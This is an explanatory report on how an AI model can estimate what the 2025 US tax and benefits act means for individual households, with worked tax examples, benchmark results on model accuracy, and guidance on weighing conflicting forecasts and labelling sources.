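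Household calculators can do the third step. PolicyEngine has one that other software, including an AI assistant, can use directly. The software sends the household's ages, earnings, state and family relationships, and receives the tax and benefit amounts it requested. In the documentation's example, a California family of four with $30,000 in earnings gets $3,924.54 in SNAP in 2026. The calculator can also compare current rules with changed ones. To find the act's effect on the family, the assistant has to enter the rules that would apply without the act as the change, because the act is now current law.

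The cents in $3,924.54 make the result look more precise than it is. The example doesn't include the family's rent, and SNAP can pay more to families with high housing costs. Society in Silico's *The Household View* lists other gaps: users may leave out savings that disqualify them, local rules may differ from the model's, and real decisions depend on documents and officials' discretion. PolicyEngine warns users that its results are only estimates and do not make anyone eligible. The model can show that the couple in their early sixties keep their SNAP if they document 80 hours of work a month, but it can't show whether they will manage to document those hours.

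The Tax Foundation also has a tax calculator that covers the act. A tax calculator alone could show the server what she gains from the child credit but not what she loses if her SNAP benefits stop.

### A bartender with one child

Take a bartender who is raising a six-year-old daughter alone. In 2026 he earns $38,000, including $10,000 in tips. He says they have "some kind of government health insurance".

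The figures under the act come from the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025). The figures without the act come from a Joint Committee on Taxation paper published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), which projects what the 2026 rules would have been if the 2017 tax cuts had expired. An assistant should take only the "present law" figures from this paper, because the paper also describes an early draft of the act with a child credit of $2,500, which Congress later cut to $2,200.

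| 2026 | Without the act | With the act |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Standard deduction | −$12,150 | −$24,150 |
| Two personal exemptions | −$10,600 | $0 |
| Tip deduction | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Taxable income | $15,250 | $3,850 |
| Income tax at 10% | $1,525 | $385 |
| Child credit | −$1,000 | −$2,085 |
| Earned income credit | −$2,172 | −$2,172 |
| **Income tax after credits** | **−$1,647** | **−$3,872** |

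The final amounts are negative because the government pays him. With the act he receives $2,225 more.

The child credit is worth up to $2,200, but he gets only $2,085. The first $385 cancels his income tax, and the government pays out no more than $1,700 of the rest. The tip deduction doesn't change his earned income credit, a payment to workers on low wages. That credit shrinks as earnings rise, and the deduction reduces his taxable income but not his earnings.

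Of the $2,225 gain, $1,200 comes from the child credit and $140 from the larger standard deduction, after subtracting the lost exemptions. The remaining $885 comes from the tip deduction. An assistant that valued the tip deduction by itself would get $1,000, which is 10 per cent of $10,000. He gains $115 less than that because the deduction lowers his tax so far that he can't use all of his child credit.

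The bartender is in the second fifth of Gale and colleagues' income distribution, where the average tax cut is $750. His tax cut is about three times as large. His gain would be about $1,200 if compared with the 2025 rules carried forward.

He probably gets no SNAP with or without the act, because he earns about $3,167 a month and the standard income limit for two people is about $2,344, or 130 per cent of the federal poverty guideline. He also earns more than the usual Medicaid limit for adults in states that have expanded the programme, which is 138 per cent of the guideline, or about $2,489 a month in Illinois workNet's *2026 Poverty Guidelines*. Some states set higher limits, so the assistant needs to know where he lives.

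### The answer in three layers

The assistant can now separate what it can calculate from what it can't.

The tax rules give him $2,225 in 2026. The assistant can be confident in this amount if he has described his situation correctly. The $885 from the tip deduction stops after 2028, while the larger child credit and standard deduction are permanent.

Other effects depend on what he or his state does. To get the tip deduction, he has to claim it on his return, and his job has to be on the list in the IRS's *Claiming “no tax on tips” deduction for occupations that customarily and regularly*. A tip suggested by the bar counts toward the deduction if customers can change it to any amount, including zero, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS finalizes deduction rules for tips, adds 3 eligible jobs*.

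His health insurance also belongs in this layer, and the effect depends on which kind he has:

- **Medicaid for himself.** He earns more than the usual limit, so he may lose it at the next eligibility check. The same would have happened without the act, so it is not an effect of the act.
- **Subsidised private insurance.** The act narrows who can get the subsidy, so he should check that he still qualifies.
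- **Public insurance only for his daughter.** The Medicaid work requirement does not apply to a six-year-old, but the state could respond to lower federal funding by cutting services she uses.

If business slows and his pay falls below $2,489 a month, he may move onto Medicaid, where the work requirement could affect him. CBO says the requirement applies to able-bodied adults without dependents, so he should be exempt, though he may have to prove it.

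The assistant should give the size and the chance of such a loss separately. Suppose he has a 5 per cent chance of losing insurance that would cost $6,000 to replace. Subtracting the expected loss of $300 from his tax gain leaves $1,925, but he will actually end up either $2,225 ahead or $3,775 behind. He might want to prepare for the second possibility.

The remaining effects depend on disputed economics. If wages are 0.4 per cent lower by 2034, as the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects, someone with his pay loses about $150 a year. If incomes end up 0.2 per cent higher, as the Tax Foundation projects, he gains about $75. The White House forecasts a raise of at least $3,945 for the average worker. His employer could also capture part of the benefit of the tip deduction by holding down his base wage, as Gale and colleagues suggest.

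The law also adds to the debt. His share of one year's cost would be nearly $3,000 if every tax unit eventually paid an equal amount, or closer to $1,000 if people paid in proportion to income.

Adding all of this to his tax gain would make the answer depend mostly on the least certain figures. An assistant could do the arithmetic correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. Counting the lowest White House wage forecast raises his gain from $2,225 to $6,170, while counting an equal share of the debt instead turns it into a loss of about $700.

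The bartender still deserves a direct answer. The assistant might say: "For 2026 you're probably better off, by about $2,200 in tax. The main thing that could change that is your health insurance, so it's worth finding out which programme you're on."

Separating the layers can favour one side of the debate. Tax cuts are easy to calculate, while Medicaid losses often depend on paperwork and state decisions. If the assistant always leads with the calculable part, a law that cuts both taxes and benefits will look better than it should. The assistant should therefore lead with whatever matters most to the user, such as the tax gain for the bartender or Medicaid and SNAP for the server.

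### Which questions are worth asking

A question is worth asking if the answer could turn a gain into a loss or change the estimate by an amount the user would care about. Each row changes one fact in the bartender's case and leaves the others alone, to show how much that fact matters.

| Change to the bartender's situation | Effect of the act's tax rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | +$2,225 |
| $15,000 in tips instead of $10,000 | +$2,225 |
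| $5,000 in tips | +$1,840 |
| No tips | +$1,340 |
| Earnings of $36,000 | +$2,025 |
| Earnings of $20,000 | +$700 |
| Child aged 17 instead of six | +$1,525 |
| No Social Security number for the parent | −$360 |

The assistant should ask whether he gets tips and roughly how much. Once tips make up $8,850 of his pay, a larger share doesn't increase his gain. A rough figure for earnings is also enough, since a difference of $2,000 changes his result by only $200. He would need to be more precise if he were close to the income limit for a benefit. The Household View describes a New York parent of a disabled child who may have less to live on earning $45,000 than earning $20,000, because some benefits stop.

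The child's age matters because the main child credit ends at 17, and only parents of young children are exempt from the work requirements. Three questions cover most of what the assistant needs, and they fit in one message:

- Who is in your household, and how old are they?
- Roughly how much do you earn, and is any of it from tips or overtime?
- Which state are you in, and does anyone have Medicaid, SNAP or subsidised health insurance?

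A user on Medicaid or SNAP may also need to say how many hours they work. The bartender doesn't, unless his income falls.

Many facts that affect a household's tax bill hardly affect how much the law changes it. The bartender's earned income credit is $2,172 under both sets of rules, so an assistant that got it wrong by the same amount in both calculations would still find a gain of $2,225. The assistant also doesn't need to ask for his employer's name, his exact pay, or how he votes.

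The missing Social Security number changes the result most. The act requires the parent as well as the child to have one for the child credit, and the parent needs one for the tip deduction. Without a number, the bartender keeps only a $500 credit for other dependents and pays $360 more than he would without the act. He couldn't get the earned income credit with or without the act.

But asking for this fact could amount to asking about his immigration status. The assistant can instead write, "This assumes that you and your daughter both have Social Security numbers that are valid for work", and briefly explain what changes if they don't. He can then correct the estimate himself without telling anyone.

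### The privacy cost of asking

Even the ordinary questions cover details that people usually give only to an accountant or a caseworker, such as their pay and health insurance. A chat service may store the answers and, depending on its policies and the user's settings, use them in later conversations or to train new models. Some of the answers could also let the system guess the user's politics. Making an estimate $50 more accurate does not justify asking the user ten such questions.

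An assistant can ask for ranges, such as "between $30,000 and $40,000", so that users disclose less, and it can explain why it needs each answer. It never needs a name or address for this calculation. It can also give a short table like the one above and let users find the row that fits them. That makes the answer longer, but users don't have to disclose anything.

If the assistant sends a user's pay and family details to an outside calculator, another organisation receives them too. PolicyEngine offers a version of its household calculator that companies can run on their own computers, and it needs only about 4 gigabytes of memory. A company that uses this version can get the same calculation without sending the details to anyone else.

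If the service has a record that the user has a six-year-old, the assistant can skip that question. It should still mention the fact in its answer, because the child may have turned seven or the user may be asking on a friend's behalf.

### When the user gives few details or none

Some people will ask only, "Does the Big Beautiful Bill help me?" The assistant should answer before asking questions, since many users won't reply to a list of them. A few recognisable cases help more than an average. The assistant could say that most people pay less tax in 2026, that a single parent with one young child and $38,000 in wages gains about $1,340 even without tips, and that someone who loses Medicaid or SNAP can lose more than the tax cuts give them. It should add that these tax gains are relative to the rules that would have applied without the act. Then it can offer a closer estimate and ask the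 three questions.

The benefits the server receives suggest that her income is low, so the tip deduction is probably worth little to her. If both children are under 17 and the family has the required Social Security numbers, the child credit can pay her up to $1,700 per child, compared with $1,000 without the act. She would gain up to $1,400 for the two children, though she may not notice it because the limit was already $1,700 in 2025.

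Losing SNAP could easily cost her more than $1,400 a year, before counting any loss of Medicaid. The assistant should tell her about the work requirements before it mentions tips. If it asks her only one question, it should ask how old her children are, because she is exempt if they are young enough.

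## How accurately can AI models do the calculation?

The bartender's gain of $2,225 came from about a dozen figures under two sets of tax rules, and a mistake in any of them could have changed the result. In the summer of 2025, even the best AI models would quite likely have got at least one figure wrong. The best models of autumn 2026 usually get such figures right when they have all the facts, but they do much worse when someone describes their situation in a sentence or two and the answer depends on how a state runs its programmes.

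### When the model has all the facts

In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Bock, Molisee and colleagues gave four models everything they needed to complete 51 fairly simple federal tax returns for 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 32 per cent of the returns without an error. It got 81 per cent of individual lines right, but an error in one line carries into every later line that depends on it.

Many of the errors were tiny. Taxpayers with a taxable income under $100,000 have to look up their tax in an official table, but the models often applied the percentage rates instead. In one case, this gave a tax of $2,789 on a taxable income of $26,000, when the correct amount was $2,792. Allowing errors of up to $5 per line raises the best score to 52 per cent. That figure is fairer here, because a $3 error doesn't matter to someone asking whether a law leaves them better off. The testers work for Column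 Tax, which makes tax calculation software, so they had an interest in finding that such software is still needed, but they published their test cases and code.

Current models do far better on a harder test. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, uses 55 invented taxpayers with returns for 2025, the first year of the act's tax changes. The model has to ask a simulated taxpayer for some of the facts. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result on 82 per cent of the returns. On 64 per cent of the returns, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly filled in every field that an accountant had marked for checking.

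PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) is closer to the server's question because it also covers benefits and state taxes. Each of 46 models estimates 18 outputs for 100 households under the 2026 rules, without looking anything up. In the results of 30 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol gave exactly the right answer 95.0 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Luna scored 92.1 per cent and cost a fifth of a cent per household, so even a free service could afford this accuracy. Models have improved quickly since February, when *PolicyBench v2* (Ghenis, 2026) reported that the best model on an earlier version came within 10 per cent of the right amount only 72 per cent of the time.

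A score of 95 per cent still means roughly one wrong output per household. Some outputs are easier to get right than a dollar amount, because they only state whether someone qualifies for a programme. The reference answers come from PolicyEngine's own model, and the documentation for its *PolicyBench* describes them as "not administrative truth", so an AI model that disagrees with them may occasionally be right.

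These tests all measure how well models calculate amounts under one set of rules. The server wants to know what the law changes, which is the difference between the amounts under two sets of rules, one of which never took effect. Training data probably includes many taxpayer guides to the actual 2026 rules, but the rules that would have applied without the act probably appear mostly in technical papers. A small percentage error in an amount can also be a large percentage error in the difference. The bartender receives $3,872 with the act, so an estimate within 10 per cent of that could be off by $387, which is 17 per cent of his gain.

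### When someone asks in their own words

The server's message contains almost none of the detail that PolicyBench provides about each household. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on questions more like hers. Its 459 scenarios involve SNAP questions, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana. The published scores use 230 of these scenarios. Another AI model plays the client and supplies further details during the conversation. SNAP experts validated about seven criteria for each answer, and the score is the share of criteria that a model meets. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9 per cent.

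Models that calculate well do not always advise well:

| Model | PolicyBench: exact answers | Public Benefits Bench: criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 95.0% (1st of 46) | 56.6% (40th of 50) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.7% (2nd) | 70.6% (4th) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.6% (3rd) | 66.5% (18th) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.8% (7th) | 74.9% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% (20th) | 76.9% (1st) |

PolicyBench tested Claude Opus 5 with its extended reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the model scored 90.0 per cent, so an assistant that skips extended reasoning to save time or money may lose some accuracy.

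The two columns measure different things. On the SNAP test, a model can state the right rule and still lose marks for omitting a notice period or a warning about theft from benefit cards. The grader is an AI model that agreed with experts on 80.6 per cent of a sample of judgements. When it was wrong, it was more often too strict than too lenient, so the models may perform somewhat better than their scores.

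Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 30 minutes on each question, and few people will wait that long for a chat reply. Price is less of an obstacle than it was. In June the top-scoring model got 68.1 per cent and cost $1.89 per question. By October, MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.9 per cent for 8 cents per question.

### Where the errors come from

AI models are usually better at arithmetic than at choosing the right rule. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which covers corporate tax, nearly every model scored highest on calculation, where the top score was 88 per cent. No model scored above 74 per cent at preparing filings or at working out which rules and rulings apply. For households, too, many errors come from choosing the wrong rule.

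A model can use a figure from the wrong year, and the latest figure isn't always the right one. In Bock and colleagues' test, a model calculating a health insurance credit for 2024 used the 2024 poverty line, $15,060, but the credit for 2024 uses the 2023 line, $14,580.

Models can also miss a change in the law. Vals AI's experts found that models did worse on the 2025 act's changes to immigrants' eligibility for SNAP than on exceptions to its work requirements. They suspect that the training data included more public discussion of the work requirements. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a 30-question pilot in which small, older models also struggled with recent changes.

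AI models can mistakenly use federal rules where state rules apply. SNAP has a federal limit on savings, but most states have waived or loosened it. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino tested about 45 models on a question about this limit. The older models wrongly said the person was probably not eligible, while the newer ones got it right. An error like this can stop an eligible person from applying, so they miss months of food aid.

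AI models can miss the rules that shrink a tax break as income rises or limit it to some families. Bock and colleagues found that models often failed on the child credit and the earned income credit for this reason. The act's $6,000 deduction for older people also shrinks, by 6 cents for each dollar of income above $75,000, so a single retiree with an income of $100,000 can deduct $4,500. A model that misses this reduction overstates her tax saving by $330 if she pays 22 per cent on her last dollar.

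**Interactions between rules.** One tax break can reduce the value of another. The bartender's tip deduction, for example, reduces his child credit. Vals AI's experts saw accuracy drop when a question combined household membership, deductions and state income limits. Even strong models have weak spots of this kind. In TaxLab, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average.

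None of these tests measures how often models confuse a bill with the law, although the 2025 act gives them many chances to. A model that used the child credit from the act's early draft would overstate the benefit by $300 per child for a parent who can use the whole credit.

### What searching and calculators change

In June, Vals AI tested a group of models with and without web search, and with either a single reply or a full conversation. These are the average scores:

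| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Search adds only 4.5 points to a single reply, while conversation adds 24.5. Vals AI concludes that models should ask follow-up questions, as a good caseworker does. That is sensible, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. In the sample conversation that Vals AI publishes, the simulated client asks many follow-up questions itself, and its instructions include points that a good answer should make. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clients knowing what to ask, which the server might not.

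More searching did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and scored 68.1 per cent. Two models did slightly worse on single replies when they could search. Some of the missing information isn't public, and then an assistant can do little more than say what it couldn't find and suggest a cautious plan. In the sample conversation, the model could not find out when Missouri removes unused benefits from a card, so it told the client this and suggested planning around the earlier deadline.

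Giving a model the official documents helps more predictably. In TaxLab, the share of GPT-6 Astra's returns with every checked field correct rose by 7.3 percentage points when the model had access to IRS guidance.

The largest measured gain came in February, when Ghenis gave three models access to PolicyEngine's household calculator. The models came within 10 per cent of the right amount between 62 and 71 per cent of the time without it, and all three scored 100 per cent with it. But the calculator had also produced the answer key, and the scoring program read the calculator's output instead of the model's final reply. The program also supplied the household's details if a model left them out. The result therefore shows little more than that the models used the calculator when they had one. To help the server, they would have to get her details in conversation, enter them correctly and explain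 the result to her accurately.

### When people rely on the answer

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader notices the mistake. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested whether professionals notice such mistakes. In summer 2025 they recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and gave each of them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. A control group worked unaided and got 49 per cent right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

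Caseworkers answered more accurately when their chatbots were more accurate, but the gains levelled off. They got 57 per cent of questions right with the least accurate group of chatbots, 73 per cent with chatbots that were 80 to 93 per cent accurate, and 76 per cent with nearly perfect ones. They often rejected good advice. On hard questions, they got only 65 per cent right with a chatbot that was always right, though the control group got just 22 per cent.

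Caseworkers also accepted bad advice. On the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, they got 38 per cent right unaided and about 20 per cent right when the suggestion was wrong, which is no better than guessing. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two thirds, while a correct one added only about 10 percentage points because most of them already knew the answer. By these figures, a chatbot has to be right more than four times in five before it helps with easy questions. This estimate is rough because it is based on four questions.

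The caseworkers' opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, even though they had four years of experience on average. The server has no casework experience. She would notice if an assistant got her children's ages wrong, but probably not if it used the wrong income limit.

Tools that people design by hand can mislead users too. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined government tools such as the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which takes taxpayers through a series of questions. They found that these tools present complicated law as though it were simple, and sometimes depart from the law as a result, either for or against the taxpayer. An AI assistant does the same when it drops exceptions to keep its answer readable. AI models can also be less consistent than these tools. An agency can correct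 a misleading sentence in its tool for everyone, whereas Bock and colleagues found that the same model could calculate the same return differently on different attempts.

### Which parts deserve a firm number

An assistant can give a firm figure for the change in a user's federal income tax when the user has described their household and a calculator has computed the tax with and without the act. It can tell the bartender "about $2,200." Without a calculator, a leading model can probably calculate his tax correctly under the current rules, but it should look up the rules that would have applied without the act, because none of these tests covers them.

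An assistant should give a range for SNAP amounts unless the user has also given their rent and other deductible costs. On whether the server will keep SNAP or Medicaid, it should give a conditional answer that states the rule, the facts that would exempt her, and the office that decides. A flat "you'll be fine" would be reckless, because the best model still misses nearly a quarter of the experts' criteria on SNAP questions.

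Good scores on tax calculations also don't justify a precise figure for her future wages or for how much better off she will feel. *HouseholdBench* (2026) includes a test in which models predict how survey respondents think changes in taxes and benefits would affect their households. A model could score well by predicting those opinions accurately, even when they are wrong.

### Mistakes that look like political bias

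Many of these errors make the act look better or worse than it is. A model trained on the tax rules from before July 2025 omits the tip deduction and predicts that the child credit will fall, so it understates what the bartender gains. It also omits the Medicaid work requirement, so it understates what the server could lose. Missing a phase-out overstates the benefit of a tax cut. If a search finds CBO's June letter instead of the August one, the model overstates the losses of the poorest households.

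A user who gets one of these answers could reasonably suspect a political slant. A developer can check by asking again after giving the model the current rules or a calculator. If the slant disappears, the model lacked information, but if the model has the right figure and still plays down the gain or loss, something else is causing the slant.

Better average accuracy won't necessarily remove the tilt, because models are more reliable on some parts of a law than on others. The 2025 act helps many households through the income tax, which models now calculate well, and hurts others through SNAP and Medicaid, where models make more mistakes. Even a model with no political leaning could be precise about the gains and vague or wrong about the losses. If a law instead raised income taxes to pay for larger benefits, the same weakness would make the losses look more certain than the gains.

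## How should an assistant weigh conflicting estimates and decide how confident to be?

Some estimates will still disagree after an assistant has matched them for baseline, year and scope. For the bartender, they disagree mostly about wages, with forecasts ranging from a small loss to a raise of several thousand dollars. The assistant has to decide how much weight to give each forecast and how confident to sound about the result.

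### Whose estimate should count for more?

The simplest rule is to give every source the same weight. It is easy to explain, and the assistant can't favour a party through its choice of weights. But anyone can move the average by publishing another estimate. Gale and colleagues collected four estimates of the act's peak effect on output, all between 0.7 and 1.2 per cent. If they average 1 per cent, adding a White House forecast of 4.75 per cent raises the average to 1.75 per cent, which is higher than any of the four. The median would stay inside their range, so it is safer when one forecast is far from the rest.

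An assistant could instead defer to Congress's official scorekeepers, the CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation. If it always quotes them, it can't choose a figure because it is convenient. But it would also repeat their mistakes and adopt their conventions, such as counting defence and border spending as a gain to households.

In principle, it makes the most sense to weight estimates by track record and method. An assistant would give more weight to analysts who have been right about similar questions, and less to a model that leaves out something important. But track records on similar questions are hard to find.

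### How accurate are the CBO's forecasts?

Each year, the CBO compares its budget projections with what happened. For fiscal 2025, CBO (2026) reports that its projections from June 2024 were 6 per cent too low for revenue and 2 per cent too low for spending. Its average misses over the past few decades, ignoring direction, are about 6 per cent for revenue and 3 per cent for spending. Tariffs account for $119 billion of the $334 billion revenue miss, and the CBO does not try to predict changes in tariffs. It also underestimated Medicaid spending by 10 per cent, compared with a usual miss of 4 per cent.

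These averages measure accuracy but not bias. A forecaster who is 6 per cent too low every year has an average miss of 6 per cent, and so does one who alternates between 6 per cent too low and 6 per cent too high, but only the first is biased. To detect bias, you have to keep the plus and minus signs on the errors.

### Is the CBO biased against Republicans?

Many Republicans say the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is biased. In June 2025, after the CBO estimated that the House bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits, Trump called it "very hostile" and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise compared it to "a referee that tries to sack our quarterback", according to a press report quoted in Econbrowser's *First thing we do, let's kill all the beancounters*. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that no CBO employee had donated to a Republican since 2000 and that many had donated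 to Democrats, according to NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a 'Partisan' Institution That Can't Be Trusted*. An opinion article in RealClearMarkets (2026) claims that the CBO has repeatedly underestimated revenue, which "encourages tax increases and discourages tax cuts".

CBO director Phillip Swagel replied that the office uses the methods Congress requires and does not argue for or against bills. Some of its staff face limits on donations and political activity, according to OPB's *Trump tax bill will add $2.4 trillion to the deficit* (2025). An article from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, defended the office, saying party leaders were attacking it for honestly describing what the bill would cost.

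Donations are weak evidence because they show what some employees prefer, not whether the numbers are wrong. The revenue claim is easier to check, and the record contradicts it. On average, the CBO's revenue projections have been 1.2 per cent too high for the coming budget year and 5.6 per cent too high for the sixth year, according to CBO's *Accuracy of Projections*. These averages let overestimates and underestimates offset each other, whereas the 6 per cent average error cited in the RealClearMarkets article ignores direction. Single years prove little, since the projections were 10 per cent too low for 2022 and 11 per cent too high for 2023.

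The critics have a better case on deficits. CBO (2024) found that its deficit projections from 1984 to 2023 tended to be too high. But its near-term errors were similar to the administration's, which suggests that deficits are hard for everyone to forecast.

Republicans also object to the CBO's growth forecasts. Leavitt called its long-run rate of 1.8 per cent a year "absurd", PBS reported. It is too early to judge a long-run forecast, but growth has so far fallen short of the White House's rival forecast. White House economists projected about 4 per cent a year through 2028, while the *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, puts actual growth at about 2.5 per cent in fiscal 2025 and 2.2 per cent in fiscal 2026. The tracker warns that outcomes can differ from projections for reasons unrelated to the act, so the shortfall does not show that the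 White House misjudged the law's effect.

That warning also applies to criticism of the CBO. A defender of the 2025 act, quoted in Erie News Now's *New CBO Report Fuels Political Clash Over Trump's "One, Big, Beautiful Bill"*, said the office was "a trillion-and-a-half off" on revenue under the 2017 tax law. Corporate tax revenue did jump in 2021 and 2022, but Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick (2024), in *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History*, note that corporate profits also grew much faster than the CBO had expected. They think the pandemic may be one reason. The CBO could therefore have estimated the law's effect correctly and still underestimated revenue because its profit forecast was too low.

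Overall, the record of revenue forecasts shows no lasting bias against tax cuts. But these reviews cover the whole federal budget, and the server needs to know who gains and who loses. Jodey Arrington, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, dismissed the CBO's first distributional letter on the bill as a "smoke and mirrors tactic" in the House Budget Committee's *Budget Chairman on CBO's Response to Democrat Hypothetical Scenarios* (2025). The forecasting record can't show whether he was right, because no one can observe how much the lowest decile would have had without the act. The CBO's estimates are a sensible starting point for the parts of a law they cover, and an assistant that departs from them should give a reason.

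### The raise that the White House forecast in 2017

The last big tax cut provides a better test of the current wage forecasts. In 2017 Congress cut the top corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had forecast that wages would rise by $4,000 to $9,000 per worker.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues put the long-run gain at less than $1,000. They use tax records to measure how much more firms invested when they got larger tax cuts. They estimate that the law's business provisions eventually raise business capital by 4.6 per cent, which raises the economy's output by about 0.9 per cent. Wages should rise by roughly the same percentage, and 1 per cent of average pay in 2017 was about $770. They also cite the economist Jason Furman, who calculated in 2017 that the council's forecast required wages to rise by 275 to 550 per cent of the cost of the tax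 cut.

Few of the early gains seem to have reached workers like the server. *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings* (Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues, 2026) compared firms of similar size in the same industries, some of which got a much larger tax cut because of their legal form. By 2019 the firms with larger cuts had invested and hired more, but only the best-paid tenth of their workers earned measurably more as a result.

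If one restaurant raises wages and its competitors have to match it, comparing the firms shows no difference even though everyone is paid more. Kennedy and colleagues therefore also looked at whole states and industries, and again found almost no effect on median earnings. But they leave out the largest public companies, and their data end after two years. The think tank FREOPP argues that the firms are not fully comparable and that wage gains tend to arrive slowly.

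Wages can rise for reasons other than a tax law, so the $4,992 rise in real wages that the council cites in *The Economic Impact of Extending Expiring Provisions* (2025) doesn't show that the White House's forecast was right, as it maintains. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget makes a similar objection to the council's figure for output in *CEA's Flawed Analysis Does Not Show TCJA Extension Would Produce 3% Growth*, attributing about three quarters of that improvement to other causes. Even Michel, who favoured the law, estimated in *An Economic History of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, that wages in 2018 were only about $1,400 above their earlier trend. Gale and Haldeman (2021), in *The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act*, found that growth in median wages had slowed.

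The White House (2026) now makes a similar wage forecast for the 2025 act. Its 2017 forecast was probably several times too high, so an assistant has good reason to give this one less weight than the others. But a poor record on wage forecasts would not justify distrusting the Treasury's count of how many people claimed the tip deduction.

### When to call a source "nonpartisan" or "left-leaning"

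A "nonpartisan" organisation is not tied to a party, but its staff may still have political views and its figures may still be wrong. American charities cannot legally support candidates, so think tanks with an obvious political lean can truthfully call themselves nonpartisan. "Left-leaning" and "right-leaning" are more informative labels for such groups, but they may lead readers to discount a figure without looking at how the analysts produced it.

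Some labels are disputed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the White House and Republicans in Congress had joined forces to discredit the CBO as "left-leaning". An assistant that calls the CBO "left-leaning" takes their side. If the user asks whether the CBO is neutral, the assistant can say that Republican leaders dispute its neutrality and then summarise the office's record.

Labelling sources unevenly can slant an answer even when every figure is correct. If an assistant writes that "the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities" expects losses while "the Tax Foundation" expects gains, it warns the reader about only one of them. It should label both or neither. A short description of a source's role often helps more than a political label, as in "White House economists, who work for the president who signed the law".

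Labels can also sway the model that reads the sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models two conflicting tables about invented people and places, and varied the source given for each table. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. The sources were fictional, so none had a track record. A model with this preference might trust a White House wage forecast just because a government published it.

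### Combining estimates that answer the same question

An assistant should combine estimates only if they measure the same thing. The gain from the child credit was $1,200 against one baseline and $200 against the other, and the average, $700, isn't the gain against either.

Suppose three analysts estimate the act's total effect on one household in 2027, with the same baseline and scope. These invented estimates are +$900, +$300 and −$200. Each has a standard deviation of $300, which means that the analyst expects to be within $300 of the truth about two thirds of the time. If each estimate *m* gets a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1, then:

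combined estimate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃

With equal weights, this gives ($900 + $300 − $200) ÷ 3, or about $333.

The uncertainty has two parts. Each analyst is unsure of their own estimate, and the analysts disagree with each other. Statisticians measure both with the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

total variance = average variance within the estimates + variance between the estimates

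Both parts use the same weights as the combined estimate. The variance within is 300², or 90,000. The variance between is the average squared distance of the three estimates from $333:

(567² + 33² + 533²) ÷ 3 ≈ 202,000

The total variance is about 292,000, so the standard deviation of the combined estimate is about $540. More than two thirds of the variance comes from disagreement among the three analyses, which an assistant that read only one of them would miss.

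The server asked whether she is better or worse off, and the chance of a gain is a more direct answer to that than the mean. If each analyst's errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the household gains is 99.9 per cent under the first analyst's estimate, 84 per cent under the second's and 25 per cent under the third's. The average is 70 per cent. If the assistant kept the mean of $333 but ignored the disagreement between the analysts, it would put the chance of a gain at 87 per cent.

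The mean can mislead because it can be positive for someone who will probably lose money. For example, a person with an 80 per cent chance of losing $200 and a 20 per cent chance of gaining $2,000 has an average gain of $240. The chance of a loss can also mislead on its own, because it leaves out how large the loss would be.

The results also depend on the weights:

| Weights on +$900, +$300 and −$200 | Combined estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of a gain |
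|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +$333 | $541 | 70% |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | +$270 | $486 | 70% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | +$610 | $485 | 88% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | +$60 | $467 | 50% |

An assistant that trusts the most optimistic analyst can tell the household that it will very probably gain, while one that trusts the most pessimistic analyst has to say the odds are about even. An assistant should therefore decide how much weight to give each analyst before it sees which party that choice helps, and use the same weights for laws passed by either party.

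### When several sources are really one

Combining many estimates reduces error only if the analysts make different mistakes. Analysts who study the 2025 act often rely on the same household surveys, the CBO's economic forecast, the Joint Committee's cost estimates and the same academic studies. If one of these is wrong, several estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two of them is *r*, they carry as much information as this number of independent estimates:

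n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, three estimates carry about as much information as 1.15 independent ones, and ten carry only as much as 1.22. No one has measured the correlation for the 2025 act. Agreement between the Tax Policy Center and Penn Wharton is still some evidence, because using separate models protects against a programming error in any one of them. Ten news stories about the same CBO letter provide no evidence beyond the letter itself.

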